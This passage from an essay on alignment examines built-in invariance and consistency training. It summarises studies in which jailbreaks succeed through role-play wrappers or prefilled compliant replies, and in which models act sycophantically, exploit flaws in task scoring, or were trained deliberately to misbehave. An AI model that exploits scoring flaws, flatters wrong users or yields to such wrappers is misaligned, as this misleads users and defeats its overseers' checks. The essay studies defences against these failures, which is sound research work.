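where r₀ and r can contain any weights. Addition has this form, because the sum of (3, 4, 5) is 3 plus the sum of (4, 5). The guarantee is that if two lists give the same output, they still do after someone adds the same item to the front of both. As with equivariance, a known change to the input has a predictable effect on the output.

The constant-answer argument still applies to this generalisation, since a network that returns the same harmful answer for every list satisfies both equations. But categories can also restrict the form of the output, which an invariance alone cannot do. Gavranović and colleagues suggest networks that learn only well-typed functions, in which, for example, no step divides a word by a number. That would rule out some faulty programs, though a well-typed program can still delete a customer's files. They also hope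 the theory will eventually let designers specify what kinds of argument a network may use to reach a conclusion, but they don't yet offer a method.

Maruyama (2025) has since proved, in *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning*, that networks with a broad class of these structures can approximate every continuous function that respects the structure. This is mixed news for a safety engineer, because some of those functions are harmful.

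Gavranović and colleagues' paper prompted a more ambitious proposal within weeks. The CyberCat Institute's post *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) proposes an architecture that guarantees an agent will try to bring about certain states of the world and avoid others, whatever it learns. The guarantee would be a first line of defence, alongside supervision and attempts to interpret the model. The post pitched a project that had no funding. The project would start by working out how preferences, which guide actions, relate to the loss that training minimises. No implementation appears to have followed.

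CyberCat Institute acknowledges that invariant preferences can only be as safe as the agent's model of the world is accurate. Suppose an architecture guarantees that a robot will never start a press when it believes somebody is inside. If the robot wrongly believes the press is empty, it can start the press without violating the guarantee.

### A chain of four sentences

Neither translation nor paraphrase gives a group acting on text, because every transformation in a group must be reversible, and both lose information. For example, the German "Freundin" means a female friend. The English "friend" doesn't specify her sex, so translating it back may give "Freund", a male friend. Paraphrases also lose details, and add others.

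A mathematician could avoid this problem by starting with the meanings. They could sort all texts into classes that mean the same and take the group of all reorderings of texts within each class. A designer could then build in the invariance by giving the network only the name of each text's class. But this sorting works only if A means the same as C whenever A means the same as B and B means the same as C, which often isn't true in everyday use. *Empirical Study of Symmetrical Reasoning in Conversational Chatbots* (2024) notes that linguists find invariance of meaning, unlike a mathematical transformation, hard to define and measure.

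A model might score how wrong an action is, from 0 for harmless to 1 for very wrong. Each sentence below slightly rewords the one before, and in some conversations people would treat the two as equivalent. For example, "Somebody took my bike" usually means somebody stole it.

| Sentence | Reasonable score | Best score with exact invariance | Best score with a tolerance of 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
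| I borrowed my neighbour's bike. | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| I took out my neighbour's bike. | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| I took my neighbour's bike. | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| I stole my neighbour's bike. | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

If the model is exactly invariant to each rewording, then

f(borrowed) = f(took out) = f(took) = f(stole)

and it has to judge borrowing and stealing alike. The score with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.45, which is badly wrong at both ends of the chain. More training wouldn't help.

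Letting the score change slightly at each step doesn't solve the problem here. If each step can change it by up to δ, the scores at the two ends of this chain can differ by up to 3δ. A δ of 0.1 allows a difference of only 0.3, but the reasonable scores differ by 0.8. Allowing the reasonable scores requires a δ of 0.4, because they jump by that much between "took out" and "took". Three steps could then change the score by 1.2, which is more than the whole scale, so the guarantee doesn't limit how much the scores at the two ends can differ.

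One could instead reject one of the steps, because "took out", unlike "took", suggests an intention to bring the bike back. That seems the right response, but whoever rejects the step has to understand the sentences and decide which difference matters morally, and the symmetry was supposed to replace that judgment.

### When a model decides what means the same

Nobody can sort every possible text by hand, so in practice a learned model would have to group texts by meaning. The main network could then be exactly invariant to any change that keeps a text in the same group. But if the model puts "She asked us to stop treatment" and "She asked us not to stop treatment" in the same group, the network must give both the same output, whatever its weights, and a proof of invariance would not reveal the mistake.

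*Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) measured how much performance dropped when paraphrases replaced exact transformations. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 16 versions of each graph problem. On counting the links in larger graphs, the average over exact transformations scored 1.00, and the average over a paraphrasing model's rewrites scored 0.87. On deciding whether smaller graphs were connected, the scores were 0.94 and 0.79.

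Part of the loss comes from drift, which is the probability that a rewriting changes the right answer. If the drift is 2% and the errors are independent, there is a 28% chance that at least one of 16 rewritings has a different right answer. An average can often still be accurate when this happens, but an exact guarantee requires every rewriting to have the same right answer. On link counting, paraphrasing improved accuracy by 6.5 to 9.8 points over asking for 16 answers to one wording. The gain was only 0.7 points when the model wrote its own paraphrases, probably because they were too similar.

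### Choosing what should not matter

Even with a perfect model of meaning, we would still have to decide which symmetries to build in. Suppose a father can rescue either his daughter or two strangers. A strict utilitarian holds that only the number of survivors matters, so the right choice would stay the same if the daughter swapped places with one of the strangers. Many other people think a parent may favour his own child, so for them the swap can change the right choice. Anyone who builds invariance to this swap into a network has adopted the utilitarian view before training begins.

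The same happens with killing and letting die. Under some moral theories, only an act's results matter, so the two are equivalent when the results are equal. Other theories distinguish them. There is no neutral list of symmetries for a designer to start from. *Alignment from equivariance II* accepts this and leaves the people in charge to decide what counts as a detail. *Moral gauge theory* likewise concedes that there is no measurable feedback from which to learn the correct symmetries.

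Any method of training a model also involves moral choices, so this objection isn't decisive. But a built-in symmetry has no exceptions beyond those the designer wrote into it. A network with a moral principle in its architecture therefore can't abandon the principle in an unforeseen case where it gives a terrible result, as a person who learned of the result could.

### Narrower versions

A designer could limit a symmetry to cases where nearly everyone accepts it. For example, the names of two employees might be interchangeable in an embezzlement case unless one of them is related to the person asking. The design by Goel and colleagues, in which an extra input selects the group, could guarantee a limited symmetry like this for any weights. A person or another program would still have to choose that input for each case.

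Another approach is to restrict the model's input to a fixed vocabulary. Instead of a free description of the bike incident, the model might receive a form with an actor, an owner, an object, and boxes for "had permission" and "returned it". Exchanging two people's identifiers is then an exact, reversible operation, and borrowing cannot change gradually into stealing because each box has a definite value.

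*Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* (2022) gives a mathematical basis for writing meaning as a symmetry. It considers languages in which a sentence's meaning follows from a list of word meanings and a general rule for combining them, where the rule depends only on each word's type. In such a language, swapping two words of the same type, along with their meanings, turns every correct pair of sentence and meaning into another correct pair. These swaps are exact symmetries, and a designer can find them from the word list.

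The difficulty is then filling in the form correctly. A language model that converts free text into the form may tick "had permission" because the writer said "borrowed", and the guarantee doesn't cover that mistake. People could fill in the form themselves, as they do with tax returns, which seems workable for narrow decisions but not for a general assistant.

Developers can also use a proposed symmetry only for metamorphic testing, and have people examine the pairs of cases where the model's answers differ. Some differences will reveal a fault in the model, and others, such as one caused by rewording "took out" as "took", will reveal a fault in the proposed symmetry. Testing doesn't guarantee anything about untested cases, but it also doesn't force the model to give wrong answers when the proposed symmetry is faulty.

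### Training a model to be consistent

Consistency training adjusts the weights to reduce such differences. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should optimise for consistency directly, because looking at one answer at a time misses many failures. One version of their method scores each pair of related answers 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and adds the average score to the usual training objective as a penalty. They keep the usual objective to prevent trivial solutions, such as giving the same answer to everything. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes related methods, which train on several paraphrases of each prompt or penalise differences between the outputs for different wordings.

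*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contains only a request, while the wrapped prompt adds something that shouldn't matter, such as the user's own guess at the answer or a role-playing story that disguises a dangerous request. Output matching trains the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with the answer it gave to the clean one. Activation matching trains it to make its internal numbers similar for the two prompts.

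With output matching, the share of attacks that succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on one benchmark fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. That is a large improvement, though about 31 of the 1,068 attacks still worked. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. The trade-off between the two methods was steep:

| Training method for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacks that succeeded, two benchmarks (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
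|---|---|---|
| Output matching | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Activation matching | 38.1 | 88.3 |

Irpan and colleagues trained only on dangerous requests that the model had refused in their clean form. They warn that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. People also had to choose the clean prompts and the ways of wrapping them.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, examined that danger with 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The table shows the average change in the rate of bad behaviour after consistency training, in percentage points, with 20 runs for each figure:

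| Bad behaviour | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The results for misleading patterns, and for output matching on sycophancy, varied too much between runs to be conclusive. But activation matching increased sycophancy in 18 of the 20 runs. Africa and Mani explain that these models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, so the training copied the fault instead of correcting it. They did not test models that scheme or deceive. They expect such behaviour to be coherent, and consistency training tends to reinforce coherent behaviour.

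The results also depend on which part of the network developers choose to make consistent. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied a model that produced increasingly distressed text when a user kept rejecting its answers. Output matching almost eliminated the distressed text, while three methods that matched internal quantities made it worse. Output matching also completely stopped attacks that begin the model's reply with the first words of a compliant answer.

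A user who writes "I believe the answer is B" may know the subject and be right, and a good model would give more weight to a correct suggestion than to a wrong one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four training methods to two small models and found that correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. One would expect this from training that rewards ignoring the suggestion.

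The learned invariance also depended on where the suggestion appeared, which in training was always before the question. When Gupta and colleagues compared suggestions that had influenced the original Llama model equally, activation matching removed 82% of the harmful influence when the suggestion came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. They also reset a few attention heads that carry such suggestions to the answer. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers, so the trained models were still using the original mechanism.
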